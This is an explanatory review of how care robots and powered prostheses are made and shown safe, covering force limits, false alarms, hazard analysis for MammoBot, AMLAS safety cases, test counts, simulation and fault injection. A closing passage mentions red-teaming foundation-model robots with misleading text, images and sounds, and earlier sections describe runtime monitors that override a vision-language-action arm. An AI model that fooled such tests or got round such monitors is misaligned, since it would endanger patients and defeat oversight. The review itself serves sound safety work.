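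Thin skin can also tear without a hard push. *Pilot parallel randomised controlled trial of protective socks against usual care* explains that skin tears often come from rubbing or a glancing blow to an arm or leg. The speed formula includes only the force straight into the flesh, so it doesn't cover a gripper dragging sideways across a forearm. Like any limit on peak force, it also doesn't account for how long the contact lasts. In *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots*, Bessler, Prange-Lasonder and colleagues (2021) call for acceptable force limits for both skin and joints.

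Some designers choose much lower forces. The bathing benchmark from He and colleagues, which builds on Behrens's figures, allows only 35 newtons on the forearm. This limits the 9-kilogram robot to 0.06 metres per second if the forearm is trapped. The humanoid in *GentleHumanoid* (2025) uses force thresholds of up to 15 newtons, partly for comfort. These are sensible precautions, but neither figure comes from measurements of injury in frail people. Until such measurements exist, developers should keep care robots well below the industrial limits.

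### False alarms and missed faults

A monitor that reacts to every doubtful reading will miss few faults but will often intervene when nothing is wrong. A prosthetic knee that stiffens unexpectedly can trip its wearer. If the wearer takes 3,000 to 4,000 steps a day, one false alarm per 1,000 steps would stiffen the knee three or four times a day. If a real fault happens once a year, there would be more than 1,000 false alarms for each real fault.

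The right threshold depends on the probability p that the fault is real and on how harmful each mistake would be. Switching to the safe state is the better choice when

p × harm of a missed fault > (1 − p) × harm of a false alarm

A false alarm delays a robot carrying towels by a few seconds. If a missed fault would be 1,000 times worse, the robot should stop as soon as the probability of a fault passes about 0.1 per cent. For a knee in mid-swing, a missed fault might be only twice as bad as a false alarm, since either could cause a fall, so the knee should wait until the probability passes 33 per cent. These ratios are guesses, but they show why a single threshold can't suit every machine or every phase of a stride.

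Waiting for several bad readings in a row before acting reduces false alarms. If each reading has a 1 per cent chance of being a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of three in a row is one in a million. In practice the readings aren't independent, because a loose connector or a knock usually disturbs several of them, so the improvement is smaller. Waiting also delays the machine's response. With a reading every 10 milliseconds, the folding knee in the earlier example bends another 4 degrees between the first bad reading and the third.

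A graded response makes the choice less all-or-nothing. Wu and colleagues recommend that clinical robots slow down, stop or hand control back to a person when uncertainty or risk increases. A robot arm can slow down on weak evidence of a fault and stop on strong evidence, so that most false alarms cause only a short delay. Wu and colleagues also include false-alarm and safety-stop rates in their proposed tests for clinical robots. Developers should report both rates along with the share of faults detected, because a monitor that always stopped the robot would get a perfect score on detection alone.

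### Three layers in RoboAssist

Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RoboAssist*, combine several of these protections in a humanoid that fetches and hands over supplies in a simulated operating theatre. They published the design in September 2026. It has three layers:

- The navigation layer slows the robot as it nears a protected area around the surgeon, and sets its speed to zero at the boundary.
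- The handover layer uses a vision-language model, which interprets camera images, to watch for people who come too close or move unexpectedly. It interrupts the vision-language-action model that moves the arm and makes the robot back away. The handover resumes only when the monitor classifies the scene as safe again.
- The runtime supervisor checks for abnormal forces, excessive joint speeds and persistent shaking. Any one of these triggers an emergency stop, which overrides the other two layers.

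The robot handed over the correct object in 14 of 15 simple trials and completed six of seven longer tasks. The team then tested its response to hazards outside the cameras' view. The robot responded protectively in 40 per cent of trials without the runtime supervisor and in all five trials with it, but five successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 45 per cent. Jia and colleagues don't report how often the supervisor stopped the robot for no reason.

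The difference in speed is more convincing. The supervisor responded to a force in about 20 milliseconds, while the vision-language model took 4.8 seconds to respond to visual input. The times aren't exactly comparable because they start from different triggers, but an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second travels half a centimetre in 20 milliseconds and 1.2 metres in 4.8 seconds. A monitor that slow can't prevent a collision with someone who moves suddenly. The supervisor's force check is fast enough to limit how long the robot keeps pushing, but it reacts only after contact, so the arm's speed still determines how hard the first impact is.

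The emergency stop is latched, so the robot stays stopped until it receives an external recovery signal, even if the readings return to normal. This prevents the robot from restarting while the surgeon is still leaning over it. Because the robot stands on two legs, the stop can't cut power to all its motors, or the robot might fall on somebody. The latch suits a robot that carries gauze, because a nurse can fetch the gauze instead. If a robot froze while holding up a patient's leg, the patient would be stuck until help arrived, so that robot would also need a checked routine for lowering the leg.

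## How are hazards found and argued about before patients are involved?

Hazard analysis is a systematic search for dangerous situations before anyone uses a machine. For example, a robot might freeze while holding a patient's leg, and it will have a safe routine for lowering the leg only if somebody thought of this during its design. Under ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, makers are expected to do a hazard analysis but can choose the method. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full account of a hazard analysis, including tables of every hazard found.

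### A robot that holds patients for breast X-rays

A breast X-ray requires the patient to hold an awkward posture, in some views with one arm raised. Some wheelchair users and people with weak upper bodies can't do this, and staff can't hold them in place because of the radiation. MammoBot, a prototype from the University of York, supports the patient under both arms with two robot arms. A sensor in each robot wrist measures force, and a thermal camera tracks the patient's posture without taking recognisable pictures. The team has tried the robot on a 50-kilogram mannequin and on a colleague, in front of a mock X-ray machine.

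Many of the usual protections don't suit this robot. It can't keep its distance or back away on contact, because it has to hold the patient. Patients also have little chance to get used to it, since they come for screening only once every three years.

The team began by mapping the whole procedure with radiographers, radiologists, roboticists and prospective users. Radiographers described the normal steps and decisions, and roboticists identified which ones a machine could safely take over. Representatives of the Spinal Injuries Association, a British charity, influenced the comfort checks by explaining what makes positioning difficult. From this work, the team produced a flow chart with eight actions, from starting the system to releasing the patient, and ten decision points. The team also wrote 19 requirements for the robot.

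The rest of the analysis depends on this chart, because a step missing from it won't be examined. The University of York's *1.3.1 Validation of safety requirements* recommends consulting clinicians and other stakeholders but warns that consultation alone isn't enough. Radiographers know the existing procedure well, but none has yet used MammoBot on a patient.

### Five guide words

SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design) searches such a chart for hazards by adapting HAZOP, a structured brainstorming method from the 1960s. For each of the 18 actions and decisions, the team used five guide words to ask how it could go wrong, skipping guide words that made no sense for that step. They recorded each deviation's causes, effects and available protection, added a recommendation, and rated how serious the deviation was.

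| Guide word | Question | Deviations found | Rated high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | What if the step doesn't happen? | 18 | 7 |
| Commission | What if it happens when it shouldn't? | 18 | 8 |
| Early | What if it happens too soon? | 12 | 7 |
| Late | What if it happens too late? | 14 | 2 |
| Value | What if a setting or reading is wrong? | 15 | 9 |
| Total | | 77 | 33 |

A high rating means the deviation could credibly lead to harm. The team rated another 19 deviations as medium, 11 as low and 14 as annoyances.

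Ten of the 14 "late" deviations were annoyances, because a robot that waits too long usually just wastes time. The two serious ones were slow responses to a fault and to a request to stop. Acting too early was much more dangerous, so MammoBot should wait when it is uncertain, unless somebody has told it to stop.

These ratings are expert judgements of severity, and the team didn't estimate how likely each deviation is. The total of 33 serious hazards is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous the robot would be. The total may also depend on how carefully the team looked for hazards.

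### Unsafe actions by people

The team then used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. STPA treats a machine and the people around it as a set of controllers, each of which acts on something and gets feedback. This helps find accidents that can happen even when every part is working. For example, a radiographer might approve a movement that the software planned correctly, even though the patient has shifted since the camera measured their posture.

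An analyst takes each control action and asks whether it would be dangerous to:

- leave it out
- perform it at all in some situations
- perform it at the wrong time or in the wrong order
- stop it too soon or continue it too long

The analyst next asks why someone would take the unsafe action. The display may be unclear, for instance, or the person may misunderstand what the robot is doing. The analyst then writes a constraint that prevents the action or makes it less harmful.

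A full STPA would also examine the commands the software sends to the arms, but the MammoBot team analysed those with SHARD and applied STPA only to people. They found 35 unsafe actions by radiographers or patients and rated 19 of them as high hazards. They also listed seven common errors that could occur at any step, such as trusting the automation too much.

Radiographers' errors mostly involved timing, attention or misreading the system. Patients' errors included moving unexpectedly and failing to report discomfort. Listing a flinch as an error forces the designers to build a robot that can cope with it, though the label seems unfair.

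### One hazard, from discovery to requirement

With both methods, the team found that the X-ray might fire before the patient and the robot's arms were still. In SHARD, this is the "early" deviation for the X-ray step, and a failed interlock could cause it. In STPA, the cause is a radiographer in a hurry who triggers the X-ray without checking the patient's posture. Either way, the image may be blurred and the patient may need a second dose of radiation. The team rated the hazard high in both analyses.

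The original requirement was for the robot to maintain the patient's posture during the X-ray and notify the radiographer of any deviation. That warning could come after the patient had received the radiation. The revised requirement locks the X-ray until the posture is stable, the arms are still and the patient is ready, all at the same time. A new requirement adds the patient's assent and the radiographer's confirmation, and another adds a settling period after any change of posture.

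If the sensors work, a hurried radiographer can no longer make this mistake. But the team hasn't specified how still the patient must be, or for how long. Someone with frequent muscle spasms might never meet the lock's conditions, and so miss the X-ray that MammoBot was built to make possible. The team will need to choose these thresholds and test them with such patients.

The team revised all 19 original requirements and added eight. One of the new requirements, that the arms move to a posture with low force and low stiffness after a fault or an interruption, could create a hazard of its own. If the arms soften while a patient is still relying on them, the patient could slump forward, and the SHARD table gives this loss of support a high rating. The team should therefore apply the guide words to the new requirements too. Stefanakos and colleagues present their results as a starting point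 for testing and don't treat them as evidence that the robot is safe.

### From hazards to a safety case

To show that a machine meets its requirements, engineers write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the machine is safe enough for a stated use. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that the nuclear, rail and aerospace industries already use safety cases. Engineers divide the main claim into smaller claims until a piece of evidence can support each one. They also state the context and assumptions behind each claim, often in a diagram.

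For MammoBot, one claim might be that the X-ray never fires while the patient is moving. This depends on two smaller claims, that the sensors detect movement and that the lock then blocks the X-ray. The team could test each separately.

Such an argument is harder to make for a learned component, because its developers replace much of the detailed specification with data. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a method for this in six stages:

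1. **Scope.** Engineers start from the hazards of the whole machine and decide which safety requirements the learned component must meet.
2. **Requirements.** They translate these into properties that they can measure, including how well the model copes with unfamiliar conditions such as a failed sensor.
3. **Data.** They check that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and keep separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification.
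4. **Learning.** Developers train candidate models, record the reasons for their choices and select a model using the internal test data.
5. **Verification.** Independent testers try the model on data that its developers have never seen, or prove some of its properties mathematically.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the model in the machine, test it in realistic scenarios and keep checking that their assumptions hold.

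Each stage of AMLAS includes a template for its part of the argument, and a problem at one stage can send the team back to an earlier one. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a car's pedestrian braking system, reports that AMLAS produces 34 items of evidence. Producing them could be a heavy burden for a small prosthetics company.

Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before use. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The original method is a poor fit for a prosthetic leg that keeps learning from its wearer as they walk, as Spanias's does, because engineers must repeat the deployment stage for each update.

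NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* adapts AMLAS to health care in England. It recommends involving clinicians in most stages, for example to judge whether the data represent real patients. It also warns that a model can be very accurate overall and still be unsafe because it misses rare conditions. Developers should set a requirement for data drift, which occurs when the data in use gradually stop resembling the training data. The maker and the health-care provider should agree on who will monitor the model and who will manage changes to it.

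That division of work suits a robot on a ward better than a prosthesis, because the wearer takes the prosthesis home, where neither the maker nor the clinic can easily see how it behaves.

### A short safety case for a prosthetic leg

Suppose a maker wants to show that its powered leg will rarely use its stair-descent settings on flat ground. A short safety case for the leg's classifier might look like this. All the figures are made up except the 100-millisecond limit.

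| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On level ground, with weight on the foot, the classifier selects stair descent for more than 100 milliseconds at most once in 100,000 steps |
| Context | Adults with one above-knee amputation, walking indoors or on pavements with this model of leg, without heavy loads |
| Data evidence | 60,000 labelled steps by 30 wearers, with varied shoes, speeds, surfaces and sensor faults |
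| Test evidence | 20,000 steps by ten other wearers, recorded by a separate team |
| Weakest link | The limit of 100 milliseconds |

The context narrows the claim considerably. If a wearer picks up a child, for example, the load on the leg changes and the safety case no longer applies. The maker would have to add tests with heavy loads or make sure wearers know about the restriction, though many would probably ignore it.

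The data also need to cover combinations of conditions. Six surfaces, five speeds, four kinds of shoe and three sensor conditions make 360 combinations. A dataset of 60,000 steps would average 167 per combination, but most steps would probably be on smooth floors at a comfortable speed, and some combinations, such as a slow step on wet grass with a noisy load cell, might not appear at all.

The 20,000 test steps are too few to demonstrate an error rate of one in 100,000. The testers can fix this by recording more steps. They also need to test the classifier while it is controlling the leg, because Shim and colleagues' networks were less accurate in live use than on recordings.

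Testing more steps wouldn't make the time limit more reliable, because the limit comes from Zhang, Liu and Huang's pilot with one able-bodied man, which included no errors involving stair settings. If amputees lose their balance after 50 milliseconds of such an error, a classifier could pass every test and still make them fall. The maker would need to test the error on amputees in a safety harness before relying on the limit.

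Someone also has to justify the error rate. For a user who takes 3,000 to 4,000 steps a day, one error in 100,000 steps is about one error a month, which seems too frequent if each could cause a fall.

### Calculating a robot's chance of finishing a job

A safety case can also use evidence from calculations. Probabilistic model checking uses a mathematical model of a machine and its surroundings to calculate how likely an outcome is. *Towards Adaptive Planning of Assistive-care Robot Tasks* (Hamilton, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2022) uses it in a planner that chooses routes for a home robot.

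The planner represents a home as 30 places joined by paths. Each path has a length and three probabilities: that the robot gets through, that it is delayed, and that it fails so badly that the mission ends. The planner finds the shortest route and the one that seems most likely to succeed. A program called PRISM then calculates each route's chance of success, and the robot takes the better one.

A robot that is held up can try again, so its chance of eventually getting along a path is

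P(gets through) / (P(gets through) + P(fails))

Suppose that each time the robot tries a path, it has a 90 per cent chance of getting through, an 8 per cent chance of being held up and a 2 per cent chance of failing (made-up figures). If it tries again whenever it is held up, its overall chance of getting through is 0.90 / 0.92, or 97.8 per cent. Its chance of completing a route is 93.6 per cent with three such paths and 80 per cent with ten.

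The planner also predicts where the person in the home will walk and assigns a higher risk to any path the robot might have to share with them. In one example, this lowered the estimated chance of success on the robot's preferred route from 97 to 40 per cent. The planner then found a detour with a chance of about 96 per cent.

Hamilton and colleagues simulated 25,000 missions at each of 11 levels of human unpredictability. The robot completed 99.82 per cent of missions when the person was fully predictable and 88.54 per cent when they were least predictable. A mission also failed if the robot had to wait ten steps in a row, so not every failure was an accident.

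The higher figure assumes that the person always takes the shortest route and moves aside when the robot asks. The robot made at least one such request in 45 per cent of the missions with a fully predictable person. Someone who uses a walking frame may not want to get up for a robot, and someone with dementia may not understand the request.

The result also depends on the probabilities that the designers gave each path. It covers only the robot's travel, so a robot that completes 99.82 per cent of its missions under this model could still drop the cups it tries to pick up.

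*The Growing Need for Assistive Robots* (Stefanakos, 2026) describes later tests with a real mobile robot in a home-like setting. The robot chose longer routes when the person was less predictable and paused when no route seemed safe enough. The predictions mainly help it avoid delays, and its onboard sensors still have to prevent collisions when someone moves unexpectedly. The planner's number can therefore support a claim that the robot will finish its job, but a claim that it won't hit anyone needs separate evidence about the sensors and brakes.

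### What can these methods miss?

One objection to safety cases is that they encourage people to confirm what they already believe. The argument starts from the claim that the machine is safe, and the people who write it often work for the company that wants to sell the machine. They can fill in every part of a template without looking hard for evidence against the claim.

AMLAS provides some protection against this. The people who collect the verification data are supposed to look for realistic ways to make the model fail, and they must hide those data from its developers. The testers should also be more independent for more critical components. A written argument helps too, because it gives an outsider something specific to challenge, such as the 100-millisecond limit.

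However, these protections apply mainly to the model. AMLAS assumes that the safety requirements for the whole machine are correct and leaves their justification to the wider safety case. A company could reduce this weakness by paying a separate team to use the same evidence to argue that the machine is unsafe.

A harder problem is that nobody can list every situation in advance. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that it is very hard to write complete requirements for a machine that works in an open setting. SHARD can also miss hazards that arise from intended behaviour, because it looks for departures from that behaviour. For example, a robot that tidies a patient's call button out of reach may be doing what its designers intended. STPA could find this hazard, since analysts using it consider when a correctly performed action is dangerous, but they would still have to think of the call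 button.

Studying a robot's surroundings as well as its tasks can reveal more hazards, such as a rug or a pet. The University of York's *Assistive robots in healthcare* describes CHIRON, a prototype that hangs from the ceiling and helps frail older people at home. Its developers held workshops with care providers and combined the results with an Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis, which looks for hazards in the places where the robot will work. This may still miss some hazards, because homes differ and people rearrange them.

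Designers can also write requirements that don't depend on the cause of a problem. MammoBot's X-ray lock only has to detect that the patient has moved, so it should work whether the cause is a spasm, a sneeze or a fire alarm, even if nobody had listed fire alarms as a risk.

For situations that no requirement covers, AMLAS calls for monitoring in use, including checks that the model's inputs still resemble its training data. Such a check could detect an unusually heavy load on a prosthetic leg, but it might not distinguish a wearer who has gained weight and needs a clinic visit from one who has just picked up a suitcase at the top of the stairs.

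## How much testing shows that such a machine is safe enough?

Monitoring can reveal problems once a machine is in use, but its maker has to decide before then whether it is ready for patients. That decision depends on testing, and it takes a very large number of tests to rule out rare, dangerous errors.

### Three years without an error

Suppose a powered leg takes n steps without a dangerous error. Its true error rate, p, may still be above zero, because the testers may have been lucky. If the steps are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would make this chance less than 5 per cent. The largest remaining p is the 95 per cent upper bound:

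(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

A person who takes 3,500 steps a day takes about 1.28 million a year. Showing that the leg makes fewer than one dangerous error a year requires about 3.8 million error-free steps, or three person-years of walking. If one dangerous error happens during the test, the requirement rises to about 4.7 person-years. Even without an error, the 20,000 test steps in the made-up safety case for a leg would rule out only rates above one in 6,700 steps, or about one dangerous error every two days.

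A target of one dangerous error per wearer per year is lenient, since it would allow 1,000 errors a year among 1,000 wearers. Showing that a prosthesis meets a target of one error per wearer every ten years would take 30 person-years of error-free walking.

Evidence builds up more slowly for a robot that lifts patients, because it acts less often. To show that it drops fewer than one patient in 10,000 lifts, testers would need 30,000 lifts without a drop. At ten lifts a day, that would take one robot more than eight years.

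### People count as well as steps

The 3/n rule assumes that each step is an independent test, but one person's steps are similar because the person wears the same socket and shoes and often walks along the same corridor. A leg that works for the first thousand of those steps will probably work for the next thousand, so the later steps add little evidence. Errors also cluster, because a shifted electrode can disrupt every step until someone fixes it.

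Suppose a leg is safe for most people but misreads one unusual way of walking. The number of people in the trial then matters more than the number of steps. Each of these trials contains three person-years of walking:

| Trial | Steps per person | Share of wearers for whom the leg could still be unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 3 people for a year | 1.28 million | Up to 63% |
| 30 people for five weeks | 128,000 | Up to 9.5% |
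| 300 people for four days | 13,000 | Up to 1% |

These figures assume that nobody has a dangerous error, and that the trial is long enough for the problem to appear in anyone who has it. A four-day trial won't reveal a signal that drifts over months or a cable that wears out, so a good trial needs many people, some of whom take part for a long time.

Testing may have to start over after a software update, because retraining a neural network can change its output for any input, including ones that the old version handled well. If a maker updated a prosthetic leg's software every month and repeated the three person-years of testing each time, it would need 36 people wearing the leg every day.

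The maker can keep some of the old evidence by running both versions on the same recordings and focusing new tests on the steps where their commands differ. Live tests are still necessary, because small differences can build up once the new version controls the leg. In *We know how to build smarter robots* (Kolhar, 2026), a test engineer at the humanoid maker Figure AI argues that when a robot keeps learning from corrections, testing must also cover the learning process. Testers should check that the robot recognises when it is uncertain, and that each correction changes its behaviour safely.

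### The ladder of evidence

Developers usually begin with tests that can't hurt anyone and work up to realistic ones. Few can run years of walking tests for every version, and it would be wrong to start with patients anyway.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | How often the software misreads real signals | How errors build up when the software controls the machine |
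| Simulation | How the machine behaves in thousands of situations, including dangerous ones | Anything the simulated body or room leaves out |
| Test rig | Whether the real motors, sensors and brakes respond in time | How a person reacts |
| Able-bodied volunteers | Faults that appear when a person is in control | How a patient with less strength or sensation copes |
| Patients in a laboratory | Whether the machine works for the people who need it | Rare errors, and problems caused by homes and habits |
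| Supervised home use | Hazards that nobody thought of | Very low error rates, or what happens without the supervisor |

A higher level of testing doesn't make the lower ones unnecessary. For instance, a rig can test a brake by dropping a dummy 300 times, which nobody should do to a patient.

### Simulated washing

Simulation can measure more than a success rate. In the bathing benchmark from He and colleagues, a separate scoring program records the contact forces and the simulated patient's joint angles, while the software under test receives only what cameras and the robot's own sensors would provide. To set the softness of the patient's flesh, the team pressed a real robot arm into the forearm and abdomen of a medical manikin, then adjusted the simulation until its forces matched the measured ones at each depth.

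Each controller made 140 runs, 20 at each of seven tasks such as touching the forearm and scrubbing the abdomen. The most successful controller, which used a language model to choose from ready-made movements, had a safe success rate of 56.4 per cent with the force limit set at 35 per cent of the pain threshold. The rate drops to 35 per cent if the limit is 20 per cent of the threshold, and rises to 71.4 per cent if it is 70 per cent. Somebody therefore has to justify the limit before the result is of much use for judging safety.

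VoxPoser, which uses language and vision models to plan a path in three dimensions, was much gentler. Its median peak force was 1.5 newtons, compared with 19.5 for the other controller, and all its successful runs were within the limit, so a test that measured only force would have ranked it best. But it completed only 27.9 per cent of runs. On the forearm tasks, it touched the right place in 57 of 60 runs but finished the job in only 20, often because it pressed too lightly to scrub or push.

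The team also tried π0.5, a vision-language-action model, without training it for the task. It had no safe successes in 140 runs, and every contact it made was with the wrong part of the body. The 3/n rule, which works for successes as well as failures, puts the model's true success rate below about 2.1 per cent. He and colleagues give 2.7 per cent because they used a two-sided interval, which is slightly wider.

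These results have the usual weaknesses of a simulation. The team matched the simulated flesh to a manikin's instead of a person's, and used the forearm's softness for the upper arm too. The patient's arm started at an angle between 45 and 60 degrees in every run, so the 140 runs cover a narrow range of postures. The benchmark is good for finding controllers that aren't ready for a patient, but a high score wouldn't be enough to show that a controller is ready.

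Simulations also need difficult conditions, because controllers can look alike in easy ones. Banyai, Banyai and Brisan (2026), in *Evaluation of a Fuzzy-Supervised PID Controller for a Parallel Rehabilitation Mechanism*, compared a controller with fixed settings to one that adjusts its settings using hand-written rules. The self-adjusting controller's average error was only 0.25 per cent lower in normal motion, but its largest error was 9 to 10 per cent lower under a sustained load. They also added sensor noise and friction to the simulation, but they had no friction measurements from a real machine and don't claim that the results apply to hardware.

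### Replaying a person's walk

The hardest part of simulating a prosthesis is simulating the wearer, who changes how they walk in response to the leg. In *A Replay-Constrained Simulation Framework for Personalization of Powered Knee–Ankle Prosthesis Controllers*, Le, Posh and colleagues (2026) recorded three above-knee amputees each walking on a powered leg for three minutes. They then replayed the hip movement and the forces from the ground in a simulation, with small corrections to the forces to keep the foot at the right angle. This avoided modelling the wearer's muscles and reflexes. Only the artificial knee and ankle could behave differently from the recording.

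The software then tried thousands of settings for the stiffness, damping and rest angle of both joints. This took 16 to 29 hours of computing for each participant and replaced an estimated 15 to 26 hours of walking. The team tested 25 of the controllers on each participant. Scores in the simulation and on the real leg had correlations of 0.96 to 0.997, and the controller that scored best on the real leg was always among the simulation's top five. That controller scored 42 to 59 per cent better than the standard one.

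Letting the software learn directly on the leg was much less successful. It made the controller worse for two of the three participants, and one of them stopped after 35 of the 50 rounds because of discomfort. These results are a good reason to do the early learning in simulation.

The correlations are less impressive than they look because the team deliberately included some poor controllers from early in training, and a group is easier to rank when some members are much worse than the rest. The score also rewards smooth movement that resembles able-bodied walking, so it doesn't measure safety.

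The method's main assumption is that the hip moves in much the same way whatever the knee does. This held fairly well in the experiment, where the thigh's angle varied by 1 to 2.3 degrees between controllers and the knee's by 2.2 to 5.5. But the participants were walking steadily on a level treadmill at 0.8 metres per second. If the knee gives way, a real wearer throws the hip forward or grabs a rail, while the replayed hip motion stays the same. The method is useful for tuning a leg but can't show whether its wearer would recover from a stumble.

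### An artificial arm that has spasms

A test rig can stand in for the patient when a test would be painful or dangerous. For *Standardized Testing and Quantitative Safety Assessment for Upper Limb Rehabilitation Robots*, Jiang, Du and colleagues (2026) built an artificial arm to test robots that exercise the arms of people who have had a stroke. The artificial arm has the size and weight of an average man's arm, six motorised joints, and sensors that measure angle and torque.

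The arm can also imitate a muscle spasm. An electromagnet pushes a catch into a toothed wheel, which brakes the joint within about 50 milliseconds. In five trials on a robot called FlexoArm1, the torque at the elbow rose suddenly from about 5 to 22 newton metres, with little variation. Moderate spasticity in patients produces only about 5 to 12 newton metres.

Jiang and colleagues argue that a robot able to handle this sudden jolt could also handle the slower rise in a real spasm. But software that looks for sudden jumps might miss a gradual increase. FlexoArm1 has no protection against spasms, so the trials showed that the artificial arm works but not that any robot can pass the test.

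The team also combined nine ratings into a safety score, using weights based partly on the opinions of six experts. FlexoArm1 scored 70.23 out of 100, which is in the "moderate safety" band that starts at 60. Its range of movement scored well, but its emergency stop scored only 55.83. The individual ratings are more useful than the total, because a weighted average can stay high even when one rating is dangerously low. With the published weights, FlexoArm1 would still have scored about 61 if its emergency stop had been rated zero. Nobody has yet checked whether robots with higher scores injure fewer people.

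### Breaking things on purpose

Sensors fail too rarely for testers to wait for it to happen. In fault-injection testing, they create the fault themselves and watch how the machine responds. This is the most practical way to test for degraded sensing:

| Problem | How testers can create it | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | Unplug a leg's load cell | Whether the knee still supports the wearer |
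| Noisy data | Add mains hum to an electrode's signal | Whether a resting hand moves |
| Delayed data | Hold back camera pictures by 200 milliseconds | Whether the robot's arm slows down |
| Biased data | Add 0.8 newtons to a force reading | How hard the robot really presses |
| Unfamiliar data | Put a heavy rucksack on the wearer | Whether the monitor detects the change |

Testers can inject faults at every stage of testing. Tao's team did this using recorded muscle signals, and Zhang, Liu and Huang made a powered knee choose the wrong mode in tests with people. Hardware-in-the-loop testing, which connects the machine's real electronics to a simulated body, can reveal timing and wiring faults that simulation alone misses. Kolhar recommends this testing for robots that copy human demonstrations, along with deliberate tests outside the training data.

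The advantage over waiting can be enormous. The risk from a fault is

harm per year = faults per year × chance that a fault causes harm

Suppose a leg's load cell fails once in ten years of wear (a made-up figure). If testers make it fail 300 times without a fall, the 3/n rule puts the chance of a fall below 1 per cent per failure. The fault would then cause fewer than one fall in 1,000 years of wear. Showing this by waiting for failures to happen in normal use would take 3,000 person-years.

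That calculation is only as accurate as the failure rate it uses, and the injected faults have to resemble real ones. A cable that briefly loses contact at every step may be harder for the software to detect than an unplugged one. The 300 failures also have to occur at different points in the stride and on different terrain.

Testing every fault on its own is manageable. Shim and colleagues' leg has 28 sensor channels. Testing five kinds of fault on each channel, in four phases of the stride and with ten repeats, takes 5,600 tests, which a rig could finish in a day if each took 15 seconds. Testing every pair of faulty channels would take more than two months, so testers have to choose which pairs to test.

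Engineers often rank faults by multiplying scores for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. Kolhar warns that this can give a catastrophic fault (10 × 1 × 1) the same rank as a minor one that is hard to detect (1 × 1 × 10). Testers should therefore start with the faults that could cause the worst injuries, even if those faults are rare.

### Able-bodied stand-ins for amputees

Many of the people who have tested powered legs aren't amputees. They wear a bypass adapter, which holds the knee or ankle still and attaches the prosthesis below or beside it. *State of the art of lower limb prosthesis simulators* (Neelen, van der Windt and colleagues, 2026) gives practical reasons for this. There are few amputees to recruit, they differ greatly from one another, and repeated trials burden them. Each new prototype may also need its own ethical approval.

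Their review found 73 studies that used adapters, including 35 that tested a new way of controlling a leg. Only four examined how well the adapters imitate an amputation.

*Transfemoral prosthetic simulators versus amputees* (Kobayashi, Jor and colleagues, 2024), one of those four, compared ten adapter users with ten above-knee amputees on a treadmill at eight speeds. The groups didn't differ significantly in step length, timing or symmetry, but differed in the vertical force on the ground as the leg took the body's weight and as it pushed off. The man in Zhang, Liu and Huang's pilot felt unstable after every 300-millisecond error that began just after landing, so adapters may be least realistic at one of the most dangerous moments of the stride.

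The comparison is also more favourable than most adapter studies would be. Its adapter users had practised for an average of 4.7 years, and nine of the ten wore a V-shaped adapter, which folds the knee tightly. Neelen and colleagues found that 48 of 51 studies with above-knee adapters used an L-shaped one, which holds the knee at about 90 degrees. With only ten people in each group, the comparison could also easily have missed real differences.

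Volunteers and patients can differ in age as well. *Development and assessment of vibrotactile feedback from the embedded sensors* describes a test of a knee prosthesis with ten able-bodied people, whose average age was 27, and one amputee, who was 57.

Adapters are still useful for early tests. In *Design and prototype validation of a laterally mounted powered hip joint prothesis*, three able-bodied people with canes tried a powered hip before any amputee did, as a safety precaution. If a leg trips a healthy volunteer, that is a good reason to keep it away from patients, but an older amputee with weaker muscles might still fall while using a leg that didn't trip the volunteers.

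### Patients in the laboratory and at home

Laboratory trials with patients are usually small, and their protections can hide failures. A harness stops a stumble from becoming a fall, so researchers should measure how much weight it takes and count every catch as a possible fall. A supervisor who steps in during a home trial can hide a failure in a similar way, so assessors have to ask what would have happened each time if nobody had been there.

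Home trials are better for finding new hazards than for proving that errors are rare. One such hazard was the forehead reflections that confused Nanavati's feeding robot. The 3/n rule also gives the number of homes to visit. If one home in 20 has a feature that confuses the robot, researchers need to test it in about 60 homes for a 95 per cent chance of encountering that feature. Most of the home trials described so far involved one or two people.

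### Deciding when a machine may go further

Developers also need rules for when a machine may move from one stage to the next. Nandi (2026), in *Researchers Propose Six-Gate Safety Framework for Autonomous Healthcare Robots*, reports on such a proposal for robots controlled by large general-purpose models. It comes from *Foundation model-enabled healthcare robots*, a perspective article in *npj Health Systems*, which combines six gates with safeguards and calls for checks throughout a robot's life. The safeguards need different kinds of evidence:

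- **Basic security.** The article treats encryption, authentication, access controls and activity logs as mandatory. An auditor can check that they are present, and a hired attacker can test whether they work.
- **Red-teaming.** Testers try to trick the model with misleading text, pictures and sounds. The 3/n rule doesn't apply here, because real attackers don't choose inputs at random. After 300 failed attempts, the next attacker may still find a trick that works every time. It matters more how skilled the testers were and how long they tried.
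- **Input filters.** These should respond to the meaning of an input instead of blocking keywords, and should cover every type of input the robot receives. Developers should report how many harmful inputs get through and how many harmless requests the filter blocks.
- **Runtime assurance.** Fault injection can show how many faults a runtime monitor catches, and long periods of normal use can show how often it raises a false alarm.

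The robots are at an early stage. The article's clearest medical example is SRT-H, a surgical robot that did the clipping and cutting in gallbladder removal on its own. It succeeded on eight pig gallbladders in a row, outside the body. That result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 31 per cent, so it justifies further research but not operating on a patient.

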